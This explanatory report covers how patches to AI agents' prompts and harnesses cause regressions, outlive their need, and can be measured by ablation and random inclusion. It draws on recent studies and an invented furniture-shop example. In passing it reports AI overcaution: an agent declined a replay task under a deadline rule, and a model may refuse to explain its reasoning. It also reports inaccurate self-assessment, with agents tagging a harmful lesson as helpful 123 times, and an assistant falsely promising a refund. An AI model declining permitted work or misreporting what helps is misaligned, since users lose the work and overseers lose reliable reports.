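Broader testing also produces more false alarms. A team that runs 20 independent evaluations at the 5 percent significance level has a 64 percent chance of seeing at least one significant difference when nothing has changed. Anthropic tested the removal of several lines on many evaluations and reported a drop on one, without saying how many cases that evaluation contained. The drop appeared for two models, so chance is a less likely explanation, and taking out the line did little harm even if the drop was a fluke.

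### Harness changes that broke earlier tasks

Some damage is so large that a few old cases would reveal it. Zhao, Zhang and Li (2026), in *Can Coding Agents Sustain Continual Evolution without Forgetting?*, studied AHE and Meta-Harness, two automatic methods for improving a coding agent's harness. Each method runs the agent on a set of tasks, examines its successes and failures, and rewrites the prompt, tools and control code. The model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, stayed the same.

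The researchers used 50 tasks that required fixing a bug, 50 that required writing a test to expose a bug, and 30 that required adding a feature. They tuned the harness for one kind of task, continued for five rounds on another, and then went back to the first:

| Tuned for | Then tuned for | Method | First task before | First task after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing bugs | Adding features | AHE | 96% | about 68% |
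| Fixing bugs | Adding features | Meta-Harness | 94% | 32% |
| Fixing bugs | Writing tests | AHE | 96% | 0% |
| Fixing bugs | Writing tests | Meta-Harness | 94% | about 2% |
| Writing tests | Adding features | Meta-Harness | 100% | 62% |

To find out why, Zhao and colleagues compared the code of the harnesses and read the records of tasks that had gone from passing to failing. They attributed 87.1 percent of these failures to a check, reminder or requirement designed for the newer task, and another 8.2 percent to changes in the agent's working procedure.

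They then added typical changes to the best bug-fixing harness, one type at a time. One change was a check that rejected any submission that altered anything except test files. That check makes sense when the task is to write tests, but fixing a bug requires changing the program, so the success rate fell from 96 percent to zero. A new working procedure, which also blocked commands that use the network, lowered the rate to 66 percent and more than tripled the time per task. Reminders about time and repeated failures left the rate at 96 percent but made the agent 79 percent slower, a regression that a test that checks only for correct answers would miss.

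The check on submissions worked as designed, but it applied to every task. The furniture shop's 30-day check could fail in the same way. If the shop later used its refund function for recalled products, the check would reject every customer whose purchase was more than 30 days old.

The near-total losses depend partly on how Zhao and colleagues set up the experiment. All the test-writing tasks originally contained the same stock sentences. With these left in, Meta-Harness wrote a rule that required test files only for tasks containing them, so the requirement didn't apply to other tasks. The researchers then reworded the tasks to rule out this shortcut, and the rule no longer appeared. The rewording was reasonable because real users don't write in stock sentences, but it removed the easiest way for the harness to tell the tasks apart.

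Adding to a harness can make an agent fail tasks it used to solve, even if nobody edits the existing parts. *EVOHARNESSBENCH* (Ke, Patil and colleagues, 2026) tested agents with growing collections of tools, written procedures ("skills") and specialist agents to delegate to. It reports that performance on previously solved tasks dropped by 12.1 percent as tools were added, 13.8 percent with skills and 46.4 percent with specialists. The exact figures are doubtful, because the paper elsewhere describes the loss from skills as much milder than the loss from tools. On one set of business tasks, agents with the full collection of tools passed 30.2 percent, while agents given only the tools each task needed passed 26.0 percent. A larger collection can therefore help on average even if the agent fails some tasks it used to solve.

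### Accepting a patch only if old behavior survives

Neither method in the coding study had to pass the old tasks before it kept a change, but a team can require this. In research on model updates, the requirement is a cap on negative flips. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) traces this cap to work that required the flip rate to be zero or below a fixed limit.

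Kang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Continual Learning*, built such a gate for an agent that revises its own prompts, memories, skills and rules for choosing among them. The agent proposes a revision, and a separate evaluator accepts it only if

- it improves results on the current task by at least a set amount,
- it breaks no more than B of the saved cases from earlier tasks that the current harness solves, and
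- its output is still valid, for example in the required format.

If several revisions qualify, the evaluator picks the one that does best on the current task. The saved cases, which Kang and colleagues call anchors, stay hidden from the part of the system that writes the revisions, so it can't tailor a revision to them.

In one experiment, the agent worked through four kinds of reasoning task in turn, with 80 anchors from each earlier task. The researchers varied only B. "Forgetting" in the table is the average fall from a task's best score to its final score, measured on separate test questions:

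| Old cases a revision may break (B) | Final accuracy | Forgetting (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61.3% | 0.39 |
| 1 | 63.5% | 1.22 |
| 3 | 62.0% | 2.00 |
| No limit | 60.1% | 3.45 |

The agent forgot less as the gate became stricter. A limit of one loss gave the best accuracy, but the differences in accuracy were small and did not hold up elsewhere. Kang and colleagues compared zero tolerance with no limit in four other experiments. Zero tolerance reduced forgetting in all four but gave higher final accuracy in only one. In one of the other three, it reduced forgetting from 7.87 points to 1.27, but the agent ended at 62.0 percent accuracy, the same as the model without any harness improvements. Without a limit, the agent reached 66.2 percent, so the gate had prevented forgetting partly by keeping out improvements.

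Zero tolerance did not bring forgetting to zero because the anchors are only a sample of the old behavior. If a patch breaks 1 percent of old behavior, 80 randomly chosen cases will miss all of the damage 45 percent of the time (0.99^80). Random variation can also make a gate that allows no losses reject a harmless patch. This will happen 55 percent of the time if the model fails each of the 80 cases by chance 1 percent of the time.

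The limit also applies to each revision separately. Once the evaluator accepts a revision that breaks an old case, the current harness no longer solves that case, so the rule no longer protects it. With a limit of one, 20 accepted revisions could break 20 old cases without violating the rule. A team can prevent this by also comparing each new version with a fixed one from several months earlier.

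### When the tests themselves become debt

Regression tests can let a harmful patch through or block a good one. *Self-Regression-Test* (Yi, Qian and colleagues, 2026) measured both errors for agents that rewrite their own skills. Its system gives each skill eight tests based on the skill's past successes and failures. Some check the answer, some check the steps that led to it, and others look for known mistakes. The system immediately rejects a revision that fails too many serious tests, but allows up to three attempts to repair one with lesser failures.

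The researchers tried the system on 300 harmful and 300 harmless edits. It missed 11 percent of the harmful ones and wrongly rejected 8 percent of the harmless ones. In one miss, an edit narrowed a skill to a single customer, and none of the eight tests involved anyone else. In one wrongful rejection, an edit only changed a date's format. If harmful patches are rare, most rejections could be mistakes even at these error rates. Among 1,000 patches of which 50 are harmful, the system would correctly reject about 45 and wrongly reject 76.

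Yi and colleagues also replayed 204 past changes to a public collection of skills, 23 of which had later needed a repair for breaking old behavior. The system would have rejected 7 of the 23, sent 4 back for changes and accepted 12. It therefore missed about half of the known regressions in changes made by people, a far larger share than in the prepared edits. The comparison is rough because it covers one project and an unknown number of other changes may have done harm that no one repaired.

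Testing patches separately also misses damage they do together. When two skills shared code and both changed in the same round, at least one was broken afterward in 29 percent of 180 trials, even though each had its own tests. Adding a test of the shared code after both changes reduced this to 18 percent.

A test can also protect a mistake. Yi and colleagues took 60 skills with bugs and recorded their wrong outputs as correct, as might happen if a team generated tests from its system's current behavior. When they then submitted the right fix for each bug, the tests blocked 31 percent of the fixes, and in 9 percent of cases the repair process restored the buggy behavior. This is a correction cascade inside the test set, because the test depends on an error and fails when someone corrects it.

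The remedy was to retire a test when a revision contradicted it but matched an answer independently known to be correct. This cut the share of fixes that were blocked from 31 to 8 percent, while missed regressions rose only from 11 to 12 percent. The rule works only if the team has a correct answer to compare with.

A test that was right when written can become wrong later. If the furniture shop extends its return period from 30 to 60 days, a test that expects the assistant to refuse the return of a sofa bought 41 days ago will block the correct new behavior. The principal of this debt is the work of finding and rewriting every test that assumes 30 days, and the interest is the time spent running those tests and disputing their results.

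Tests also become less useful as people start using a system differently. In one of Yi and colleagues' experiments, a test set that never changed covered 71 percent of the older tasks. Rewriting it every 50 rounds raised coverage to 86 percent, and rewriting it after every update raised it to 89 percent but increased the running time added by testing from 14 to 23.5 percent. But by the end of the 50-round schedule, the tests no longer covered 22 percent of the behaviors they had protected at the start. Carrying over the most serious tests each time cut that loss to 9 percent.

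Who writes the new tests, and when, also affects how much damage they miss. Yi and colleagues normally kept the tests fixed while the agent repaired a rejected revision, and 9 percent of the repaired versions still broke older tasks. When the system instead wrote new tests based on the revision it was judging, 24 percent did.

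## Why patches stay after they stop being needed

A patch stops being needed when a new model no longer makes the mistake the patch was written to correct. This is easy to miss because, as long as the patch stays in the prompt, a model that no longer needs it gives the same answers as one that does. People then leave the patch in place because they can't tell whether deleting it is safe.

### Replaying old failures without their fixes

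A team can find out which kind of model it has by removing the rule and repeating the task. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (Hassanzadeh Aliabadi, 2026) reports this test for five of 118 logged failures. The log covers about six weeks in which three AI agent tools edited a personal repository of notes and scripts for job applications, language study and paperwork. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi responded to 23 of the failures with a written rule and to 38 with code, such as an automatic check. For the other 57, correcting the affected document was enough. The setup had no automatic way to retire old fixes.

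For each of the five failures, Hassanzadeh Aliabadi made two copies of the repository, one as it stood just before the fix and one with only that fix added. Claude Sonnet 5.5 then attempted the original task three times in each copy:

| Past failure | Fix | Failures without the fix | Failures with the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving old totals in the documentation after adding a skill | Automatic check at each commit | 3 of 3 | 0 of 2 |
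| Quoting a decision that a later log entry had reversed | Written rule | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Using an em-dash in a cover letter | Automatic check at each commit | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Wiping uncommitted notes with a destructive command | Automatic check before each command | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Estimating at least twice the real running time | Written rule | Agent declined the task | Agent declined the task |

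The agent finished four of the five tasks. In three of those, the old failure never happened, whether or not its fix was in place. In the fourth, the outdated totals came back. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi attributes that failure to the repository rather than the model, because every new skill makes statements in other files false. A check that compares the totals with the files therefore stays useful after an upgrade.

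The three clean results are weaker evidence than they seem. The repository's written ban on em-dashes was present in both copies, so the em-dash replay tested only the automatic check. The agent never tried the destructive command, so the guard against it had nothing to block. Only the replay about the reversed decision both removed a written rule and put the agent in the situation the rule was for. Three runs are also very few. An agent that still quoted the wrong decision a third of the time would get through three runs without a mistake 30 percent of the time (0.667³).

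The original failures happened with Claude Opus models and in Antigravity, a different agent tool. Nobody replayed the reversed-decision task on the model that had first failed it, so the reconstructed task may lack whatever caused the mistake. Older models provide a little evidence about em-dashes. Together, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 5 used an em-dash in 2 of 12 letters, while Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash used none in 12. But if the two letters with em-dashes were distributed at random among the 24, both would come from the older models 24 percent of the time.

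The agent declined the fifth task because it was following another rule, to put off inessential work when deadlines were close. It read the date from the computer's clock, so the deadlines in the old copy looked imminent. Sonnet 4.5 did attempt the task, and it overestimated the running time in two of three runs without the rule on estimates and two of three with it. So some patches may be useless because they never worked, not because a better model made them unnecessary.

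### Rules that a stronger model barely needed

Giampieri (2026) reports larger numbers in *Cortex*, which describes a tool of the same name. The tool looks for corrections a programmer keeps making, writes a rule to make them unnecessary, and keeps the rule only if repeated trials show that it helps. Giampieri tested it on a small, purpose-built project with four conventions that a model tends to break, such as reading the current time only through the project's own clock module.

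Giampieri let Cortex build a set of four items, mostly rules, by correcting Claude Haiku 4.5, and then tried the set on new tasks with two models:

| Model | Tasks passed without the rules | Tasks passed with the rules | Gain (points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.8% | 87.5% | 66.7 | 51.7 to 80.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88.9% | 94.4% | 5.6 | −2.8 to 13.9 |

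With Sonnet 5, the gain from the full set could be zero. Giampieri then removed one item at a time, with three attempts at each task, and two of the four looked removable. The case was clear for the rule about handling money, since Sonnet 5 had passed every new money task without any rules. It was doubtful for the checklist for writing exporters, because exporter tasks still gained the most from the full set. Sonnet 5 still needed the rule about keeping a changelog, and had five fewer successful runs without it.

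These figures come from one set of rules. The comparison also overstates what an upgrade within one line of models would do, because Haiku is Anthropic's smaller line, so the two models differ in size as well as age. The project still required the conventions under both models, and only the written reminders had become mostly unnecessary.

Someone who looks only at pass rates might also delete rules that save money. With Sonnet 5, an attempt cost $0.205 with the rules, about 10 percent less than the $0.228 it cost without them.

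### What Anthropic and OpenAI advise

Model developers now tell customers to remove old instructions. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) reports that the company removed over 80 percent of Claude Code's system prompt for models such as Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, with no measurable loss on its coding evaluations.

One of the deleted instructions told Claude to write no comments in code by default and never more than one short line. It was a patch for older models, which often wrote incorrect comments, so Anthropic accepted that the rule would sometimes be wrong, for example in very complex code. In the new prompt, Anthropic asks Claude to write code that reads like the code around it, including how many comments it has. Anthropic had also found requests with conflicting instructions about documentation from the system prompt, skills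 and the user. Claude could usually work out what the user wanted, but had to think harder.

Keeping an old rule can do more harm than wasting space, because a newer model may follow it too well. The table combines advice from Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* and OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide*:

| Old instruction | Effect on a newer model | Advice |
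|---|---|---|
| "CRITICAL: You MUST use this tool when..." | Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 may use the tool too often | Write "Use this tool when..." |
| Check your answer before finishing | Claude Opus 5 may check too much, which takes time and money | Remove it |
| A long block of rules against lists and Markdown | Claude Fable 5.1 may leave out structure that the content needs | Remove or shorten it |
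| Explain your internal reasoning in the reply | Claude Fable 5 may refuse, and an older model may have to answer | Remove it and use the separate thinking output |
| Detailed steps for doing the task | GPT-5.5 may give mechanical answers | Describe the result you want |

Someone wrote the instruction in the first row in capitals because an earlier model often failed to use the tool. Newer models respond more strongly to the system prompt, so the same capitals now make them use the tool too often.

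In *Using GPT-6*, OpenAI strongly recommends auditing skills and files such as AGENTS.md, because GPT-6 Astra can be more sensitive to the instructions in them. Unclear or conflicting guidance may make the model stop and ask before it has done the work. OpenAI suggests telling the model to name the file and quote the instruction responsible whenever a skill makes it pause. This would help a maintainer find a troublesome patch, but only if the patch causes a visible pause.

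When a product lets customers choose between models, a patch can be obsolete for one model and still necessary for another. Anthropic says to delete instructions that tell Opus 5 to check its work, but recommends explicit self-checks on long tasks for Fable 5. Opus 5 tends to write long replies and needs a request to be concise, while Fable 5.1 writes so few progress updates that users should remove any instruction to keep them short. Product Compass' *Claude Fable 5 Prompting*, a newsletter whose writer captured the prompts that Claude Code sends, reports that the shortened system prompt goes only to the most advanced models. For Opus, that prompt had shrunk from 2,686 words to 830, or to 514 with the memory feature off.

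New models also prompt new patches. OpenAI supplies ready-made paragraphs to stop GPT-6 Astra from asking too many questions, running more tests than a small change needs, and using stock phrases. If customers paste these paragraphs into their prompts, some will probably still be there when a later model no longer needs them.

The guides mostly state these effects without giving figures. Anthropic's claim of "no measurable loss" resembles its finding in April that the word limits in Claude Code's prompt caused no regressions. A broader set of evaluations later contradicted that finding. A vendor can describe how its model has changed, but it can't know which lines in a customer's prompt were written for the old behavior. Anthropic tells users to consider removing older instructions if the model does better without them, so users have to do the testing themselves.

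An obsolete sentence can stay in a prompt because it produces no error. Developers promptly remove an old patch when it does cause one. For example, they used to write the first few words of Claude's reply themselves to skip an introduction or get around an unnecessary refusal. Since the Claude 4.6 models, any request that ends with such a partial reply returns an error, so developers had to find and replace this patch.

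### Why adding is easier than deleting

Someone who adds a rule sees a failure stop, while the burden of the extra line is spread over every later session. Whoever deletes the rule gains very little and may cause a failure that everyone notices. Chakrabarti argues that this imbalance becomes much worse once people forget why the rule is there.

If nobody recorded why a rule was added, a maintainer has to find out what it does by experiment. Removing one rule at a time can mislead, because two rules that do the same job each look unnecessary while the other is present. A complete test would try every combination, and the median rule file in Chakrabarti's data ended with 39 instructions, which gives 2³⁹ combinations, or about 550 billion. With a note that the rule was added because the model once promised a refund on an old sofa, the maintainer can start by testing that case.

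Chakrabarti traced 247,694 instructions through the histories of 1,867 public repositories, noting when each one appeared and when, if ever, it disappeared. Outside wholesale rewrites, a commit is less likely to delete an older instruction, with age measured as the number of commits to the file since the instruction was added.

### How forgetting makes rules permanent

Chakrabarti's model assumes that a maintainer deletes a rule only when two things are true: somebody can still recover the reason for it, and the rule turns out to be unnecessary. The chance of deletion at age a is then

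h(a) = s × e^(−ba)

where s is the chance that a rule is unnecessary and e^(−ba) is the chance that its reason is still recoverable. The best fit was s = 0.072 and b = 0.222, which means that the chance of recovering a reason halves every 3.1 commits.

With these values, a rule has a 5.8 percent chance of deletion at the first commit after it appears, 4.6 percent at the second, 0.8 percent at the tenth and less than 0.1 percent at the twentieth. The share of rules that survive is the product of the chances of surviving each commit, 0.942 × 0.954 × 0.963 and so on. About 77 percent remain after ten commits, and the share never falls below 74.5 percent.

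A fixed share of rules is never deleted because the chance of deletion falls so fast that, summed over all future commits, it comes to only about 0.29 here. If the chance stayed at 5.8 percent per commit, 55 percent of rules would remain after ten commits and 5 percent after fifty, and eventually all of them would be deleted. Because forgetting lowers the chance, a team that adds ten rules per commit keeps about seven and a half of them permanently, so the file grows at a steady rate even if the project's needs never change.

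The 74.5 percent figure is an extrapolation that excludes wholesale rewrites, which Chakrabarti defines as commits that remove at least three quarters of a file's instructions. Those rewrites account for 67 percent of all disappearances. When they are included, about half of the tracked instructions had disappeared by the end of their recorded histories. So most rules are unlikely to be singled out for deletion, but many eventually disappear when someone removes most of the file.

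Nobody measured what maintainers remembered. Chakrabarti infers forgetting from the pattern of deletions, after comparing it with four other explanations.

In the data, old rules are less likely to be deleted than new ones. The reverse would be true if people deleted rules as they went out of date or as the project moved on to other concerns. This means that people rarely delete rules when they stop being useful, not that the rules stay useful.

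A file with twice as many rules had only about 1.7 times as many deletions, so limited time for pruning may explain part of the pattern. If maintainers had a fixed amount of time, the number of deletions would not have risen with file size at all. But a rule's chance of deletion still fell with age after Chakrabarti allowed for file size.

The rate could also fall without any forgetting if fragile rules disappear early and leave sturdier ones behind. In the main analysis, a model of this kind fitted very badly, worse than assuming no change with age. In an alternative analysis in the paper's appendix, it came much closer to the forgetting model, scoring 0.54 against 0.66 on a scale where 1 is a perfect fit. The paper's main text overstates how clearly the results exclude this explanation.

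The most direct sign of forgetting is that people delete their own instructions 1.33 times as often as other people's. But this would also happen if people watched a rule they had added for a few sessions, removed it if it didn't work, and then stopped paying attention. Chakrabarti did not test that possibility, and 3.1 commits can happen in a single afternoon, which is little time to forget a reason. Under either explanation, a patch that survives its first few weeks will probably stay until somebody rewrites the file.

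### What happens after a rewrite

Chakrabarti studied the effect of rewrites by aligning 52 files on the date of each file's first rewrite. Before that date, the median file had been growing by 2.8 percent per commit. The rewrite removed 73 percent of its instructions, and afterward it grew by 4.8 percent per commit.

The second rate is higher partly because the file is much smaller after the rewrite. A file with 100 instructions just before the rewrite typically had about 79 instructions ten commits earlier, 27 right after the rewrite and 39 ten commits after that. It therefore gained about 21 instructions in the ten commits before the rewrite and 12 in the ten after. Under the loosest of three definitions of a rewrite, even the percentage rate was no higher afterward. The data do support the more modest claim that files start growing again immediately.

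Some of the new growth comes from people adding old rules back. Of the added instructions that repeated one the file used to contain, 60 percent restored one that a rewrite had removed. People had either needed the rule after all or written the same unnecessary rule twice.

Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's repository went through a small version of this cycle. After an automatic check limited the size of the main rule file, rules moved into skills and other files, and the total reached 17,366 words within three weeks. Merging repeated clauses and shortening explanations by hand reduced it to 11,877. Three weeks later it had grown to 15,122.

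### Comments that record reasons

Programmers often write comments to explain why a piece of code is there, but rule files rarely include such explanations. Only 0.9 percent of the instructions in Chakrabarti's data included a phrase such as "because" or "so that". Files that had ever contained such a phrase were a third less likely to be rewritten than other files of the same size and age, although this may be because careful teams both give reasons and avoid the need for rewrites.

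Chakrabarti therefore ran an experiment on a benchmark of writing tasks with instructions that a program can check, such as using no commas or writing a certain number of sentences. Chakrabarti hid these instructions, and a language model acting as maintainer had to rediscover them. In each round, another model wrote an answer using the current prompt, and a program checked it against two of the hidden instructions. If the answer failed, the maintainer got a vague complaint, such as that the number of sentences was wrong. It could then add or delete instructions in the prompt. Each round used a new maintainer with no memory of earlier rounds.

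In one version, each instruction carried a comment that later maintainers could read. The software removed the comments before the writing model saw the prompt. These are the averages for 184 tasks after 51 rounds:

| Prompt | Instructions | Size above the original | Hidden requirements met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without comments | 6.6 | 211.3% | 44.0% |
| With comments giving reasons | 2.2 | 1.4% | 44.0% |

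The comments kept the prompts short without making them less effective. But neither kind of maintainer found most of the information it needed. Meeting 44 percent of the requirements is a poor result when the benchmark's own instructions met 85.6 percent and an empty prompt met 22 percent.

The content of the comments also mattered. The successful ones followed a fixed form that gave the failure that prompted the instruction, the suspected requirement, the observation that would disprove it and the guesses already ruled out. In a shorter test, prompts with free-form notes stayed as large as prompts with no comments. In another, comments copied from unrelated tasks shortened prompts as much as real comments did, but the share of requirements the answers met was 5 percentage points lower. Maintainers apparently delete a line more readily when it comes with an explanation, even a wrong one.

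The comments mattered more for more capable models. Without them, Claude Haiku 4.5's prompts grew to 1.7 times their original size, and Claude Opus 5's grew to 6.7 times. A team that hands its rule file to a more capable model without recording the reasons for its rules may therefore see the file grow faster.

The experiment shows that recorded reasons help maintainers discard bad guesses. Because the hidden requirements and the writing model stayed the same throughout, it doesn't test whether recorded reasons also help maintainers notice that a new model has made a good rule unnecessary.

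Chakrabarti also tried the idea on 11 real rule files. One model reconstructed a reason for every instruction from the repository's history, and another then pruned the file. The second model cut 17 percent of the instructions when it had the reasons and 6 percent when it didn't. The agent's work afterward met 44.2 percent of the relevant instructions with the files pruned using reasons, 37.6 percent with the files pruned without them, and 42.1 percent with the unpruned files. Pruning with reasons was therefore only about two points better than leaving the files alone, based on a single run. Still, a team that never recorded its reasons may be able to recover some from old commits.

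### What a patch record should hold

These findings suggest that the record for a patch should include the incident, the suspected cause and any causes already ruled out, since Chakrabarti's maintainers did well with that information and badly with loose notes. It should also include the model version, because the same rule can be essential for one model and harmful for another. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi recommends recording the version, along with a date for testing the rule again.

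The record also needs a test that reproduces the failure, and someone should run it on the day the patch goes in, using the model that failed. Otherwise a clean result a year later may only mean that the test never triggered the mistake, and the replay of the reversed decision is open to the same doubt. The record should list related patches, because another rule can do the same job or, like the rule about deadlines, prevent the test from running. It should also name an owner so that other people know whom to ask.

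Here is an invented record for the furniture shop's prompt line:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Patch | System prompt: "Never promise a refund. Say that the returns desk will decide." |
| Incident | March 9: the assistant promised a full refund on a sofa delivered 41 days earlier. The limit is 30 days. |
| Suspected cause | The model doesn't compare the delivery date with the policy. Ruled out: a missing date. The order record contained it. |
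| Model version | Version 2 of the rented model |
| Test | Sofa request, ten runs each way: 7 false promises without the line, none with it. Request about a ten-day-old lamp: 10 correct answers without the line, 1 with it. |
| Owner | Head of customer service |
| Related patches | The 30-day check in the refund function, which blocks a late payment but not a promise |
| Retest | When the model or the return period changes, and by September 9 at the latest. Delete the line if 30 sofa runs without it produce no false promise. |

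The record includes the lamp because it shows a problem the patch causes. If the next model answers both customers correctly without the line, the shop has both a reason to delete it and evidence that it can. The record specifies 30 runs because three would prove little. A model that still made the mistake 10 percent of the time would get through 30 runs without a false promise only about 4 percent of the time. Such tests can be cheap. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's 30 replays took ten minutes and cost about $3.55.

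Most of the record should stay out of the prompt. When Chakrabarti let the writing model see the maintainers' comments, the prompts ended up larger and the answers were no better. But a short statement of purpose is worth including. If a prompt tells Claude to avoid ellipses, Anthropic recommends adding that a text-to-speech program will read the reply aloud, because the model can generalize from the explanation. That reason also helps the next maintainer, who can drop the rule if the company stops reading replies aloud.

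A record can mislead, because a line may now also prevent failures that nobody wrote down. Giampieri cites a study of skills for physical agents, in which deleting clauses after a model upgrade left safety conditions such as consent untested, because none of the test tasks involved them. In the shop, "never promise a refund" may now also stop the assistant from promising refunds on custom-made tables, which the shop doesn't take back. The sofa test would not reveal this. Chakrabarti advises keeping a person involved in deletions and not removing safety-relevant instructions automatically.

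## How to measure what each rule contributes

The sofa test shows only whether the furniture shop's model still makes one particular mistake. The shop has to compare the assistant's results with and without each line of the prompt to learn what the other lines do and how the refund line affects conversations that aren't about sofas.

### Removing one rule at a time

The simplest comparison is leave-one-out ablation, which measures a rule's contribution as the drop in results when only that rule is removed. Anthropic used it to find the length limits that hurt Claude Code. Testing a prompt with n rules requires n + 1 versions, the full prompt and one version without each rule.

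The method works well when there are few rules and each does a separate job. Chakrabarti used it to check the benchmark instructions behind the experiment with hidden requirements. Dropping the unnecessary instructions reduced the average number per prompt from 2.2 to 1.8, and the share of requirements met fell by only 0.2 points.

Measuring each rule's contribution by removing one rule at a time fails when two rules do the same job. Suppose one line in a shop's prompt forbids promising a refund, and another leaves every refund decision to the returns desk. Either line alone raises the success rate by 10 points, and having both adds nothing more. Removing just one of them doesn't change the success rate, but removing both lowers it by 10 points.

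Leave-one-out also double-counts the benefit of rules that only work together. Suppose one rule is to look up the delivery date, and another gives the 30-day limit. Neither helps alone, but together they raise the success rate by 10 points. Removing either rule loses all 10 points, so leave-one-out credits each with 10, for a total of 20.

A rule file can also overlap with text outside it. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) had coding agents write rule files for existing projects. The files did not help the agents solve more tasks while the projects kept their ordinary documentation. When the researchers deleted that documentation, the files improved the success rate by 2.7 percent on average. Measured by leave-one-out with the documentation in place, the files contributed nothing, but only because the documentation contained the same information.

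Testing every combination of rules would avoid both errors, but n rules have 2ⁿ combinations. Even eight rules require 256 tests, each with many runs.

### Including rules at random

Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Memory from Unstable Growth*, use random combinations instead of all of them. They study "playbooks", lists of lessons that an agent writes for itself after each task and reads before later ones. Their measurement has three steps:

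1. Sort the lessons into blocks of related ones. The researchers used eight blocks per playbook.
2. For each attempt at a practice task, include each block with probability one half, as if by flipping a separate coin for every block.
3. After several hundred attempts, compare the success rate of the attempts that included a block with that of the attempts that left it out.

The comparison also adjusts for task difficulty, so a block doesn't look good merely because it was often present on easy tasks. Every attempt provides information about all eight blocks, since each block is either included or left out.

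Because the coin flips are independent, the other blocks are about equally common on both sides of each comparison. The difference in success therefore estimates how much a block adds on average, over everything else that might be in the prompt:

value of block j = average over T of [V(T and j) − V(T)]

Here T is a combination of the other blocks, V is the success rate with a given combination, and every T counts equally. This average is called the Banzhaf value, after John Banzhaf, who published it in a 1965 article on weighted voting.

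The table applies it to the shop's two pairs of lines, with g for the gain of 10 points:

| | Gain from line A without B | Gain from line A with B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either line is enough | g | 0 | g/2 |
| Both lines are needed | 0 | g | g/2 |

Leave-one-out measures only the gain when B is present, which is the middle column. The Banzhaf value gives each line g/2, or 5 points, in both cases, so the two values add up to the 10 points the lines contribute together.

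Each line has the same value whether either line is enough or both are needed, so the shop can't use the value alone to decide what to delete. It should drop one line in the first case and keep both in the second. To tell the cases apart, it can compute V(both) − V(A) − V(B) + V(neither), which is −g in the first case and +g in the second. The shop can estimate this from the same random runs, but the standard error is twice as large because the runs are split into four groups instead of two.

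Extra copies of a rule also lower the measured value of each copy. If any one of five lines is enough, a line adds something only when the other four are absent, which happens one time in 16, so each gets g/16. Grouping related rules mostly prevents this, since copies tend to land in the same block and are included or removed together.

### Why single rules disappear in the noise

Blocks are also necessary because one rule rarely changes the success rate enough to measure. Let σ² be the variance of the result of a single run. With n runs, about half include the block and half don't, so the variance of the difference between the two success rates is

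σ²/(n/2) + σ²/(n/2) = 4σ²/n

If the agent succeeds half the time, σ² is 0.25. With 400 runs, the variance of the estimated effect is 4 × 0.25 / 400 = 0.0025, and the standard error is its square root, 0.05, or 5 percentage points. A block would need an effect of about 10 points to be clearly distinguishable from zero. A rule that improves success by 2 points would not be detectable, and reducing the standard error to 1 point would take 10,000 runs.

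Leave-one-out testing needs even more runs. With eight blocks, it divides the runs among nine versions of the prompt, and Pham and colleagues calculate that it takes 4.5 times as many runs for the same precision. By the same formula, (n + 1)/2, where n is the number of blocks or rules, testing 39 rules separately would take 20 times as many.

A patch can also work well and barely change average success. If 2 percent of the shop's conversations concern late returns, and the assistant gets half of those wrong without the refund line, a perfect fix raises overall success by 1 percentage point. Thirty runs of the sofa test would show far more about whether that line works than 400 runs on ordinary conversations. Random inclusion is more useful for finding large side effects, such as a block of rules that makes the assistant worse at everything. The shop should run it on test conversations, not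 on customers, and keep lasting requirements such as privacy rules in every version.

### How agents misjudged their own rules

Pham and colleagues tried their method on two systems that write playbooks, using three open models and three benchmarks, for 19 combinations in all. In each one the system wrote three playbooks from the same training tasks in different orders. The researchers cut each playbook down to blocks with a positive measured effect, with at most 40 percent of the original text. They then used fresh practice tasks to choose among the three whole playbooks, the three shortened ones and no playbook. These are the average scores on separate tasks, out of 100:

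| What the agent read | Average success |
|---|---|
| No playbook | 54.1 |
| One whole playbook | 55.5 |
| Lessons chosen by the agent's own judgment | 53.8 |
| Lessons chosen at random | 53.9 |
| Blocks with a positive measured effect, from one playbook | 61.6 |
| The best of three whole playbooks, or none | 66.4 |
| The full method | 66.9 |

The agents' own selections did no better than random ones. But measuring blocks accounts for little of the full method's lead, because choosing the best whole playbook, or none, already gives 66.4. With a single playbook, using practice tasks to decide whether to use it gives 62.1, slightly more than measuring its blocks and shortening it. So a team with a short rule file should probably test the whole file first.

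Choosing between playbooks mattered so much because the same procedure could produce playbooks of very different quality. In one setting, the agent scored 78.4 without a playbook and 82.5, 58.9 and 30.0 with the three generated playbooks. In another, its score fell from 78.4 to 8.7 with the worst playbook.

Measuring blocks became more valuable as playbooks grew. In a further experiment, the researchers let one system, ACE, keep adding lessons for up to ten passes over the training tasks. The full method then beat choosing among whole playbooks by an average of 3.1 points across nine settings, and by 11 points in one. However, writing, measuring and comparing three playbooks took about five times as many tokens as writing one.

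In ACE, the model reviews each attempt and tags the lessons that affected it as helpful or harmful. In the setting with the worst playbook, one lesson was always to supply a non-empty text answer when calling the function that ends a task, though many of the tasks expect no answer. The agent gave an answer anyway in 69.0 percent of those tasks when the block containing this lesson was in the prompt, and in 37.5 percent when the block was absent. The whole block lowered success by almost 32 points, but the agent had tagged the lesson as helpful 123 times and never as harmful.

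Every task ends with that function call, so the lesson seemed relevant every time. The agent had no run of the same task without the lesson for comparison, and its only feedback was whether it had passed or failed. When the feedback included which individual tests had failed, the agent did not write rules of this kind. Over 81 blocks, the rank correlation between helpful tags and measured effects was only 0.21 (1 would be perfect agreement). The smallest model did somewhat better in one respect, since its harmful blocks received more harmful tags than helpful ones.

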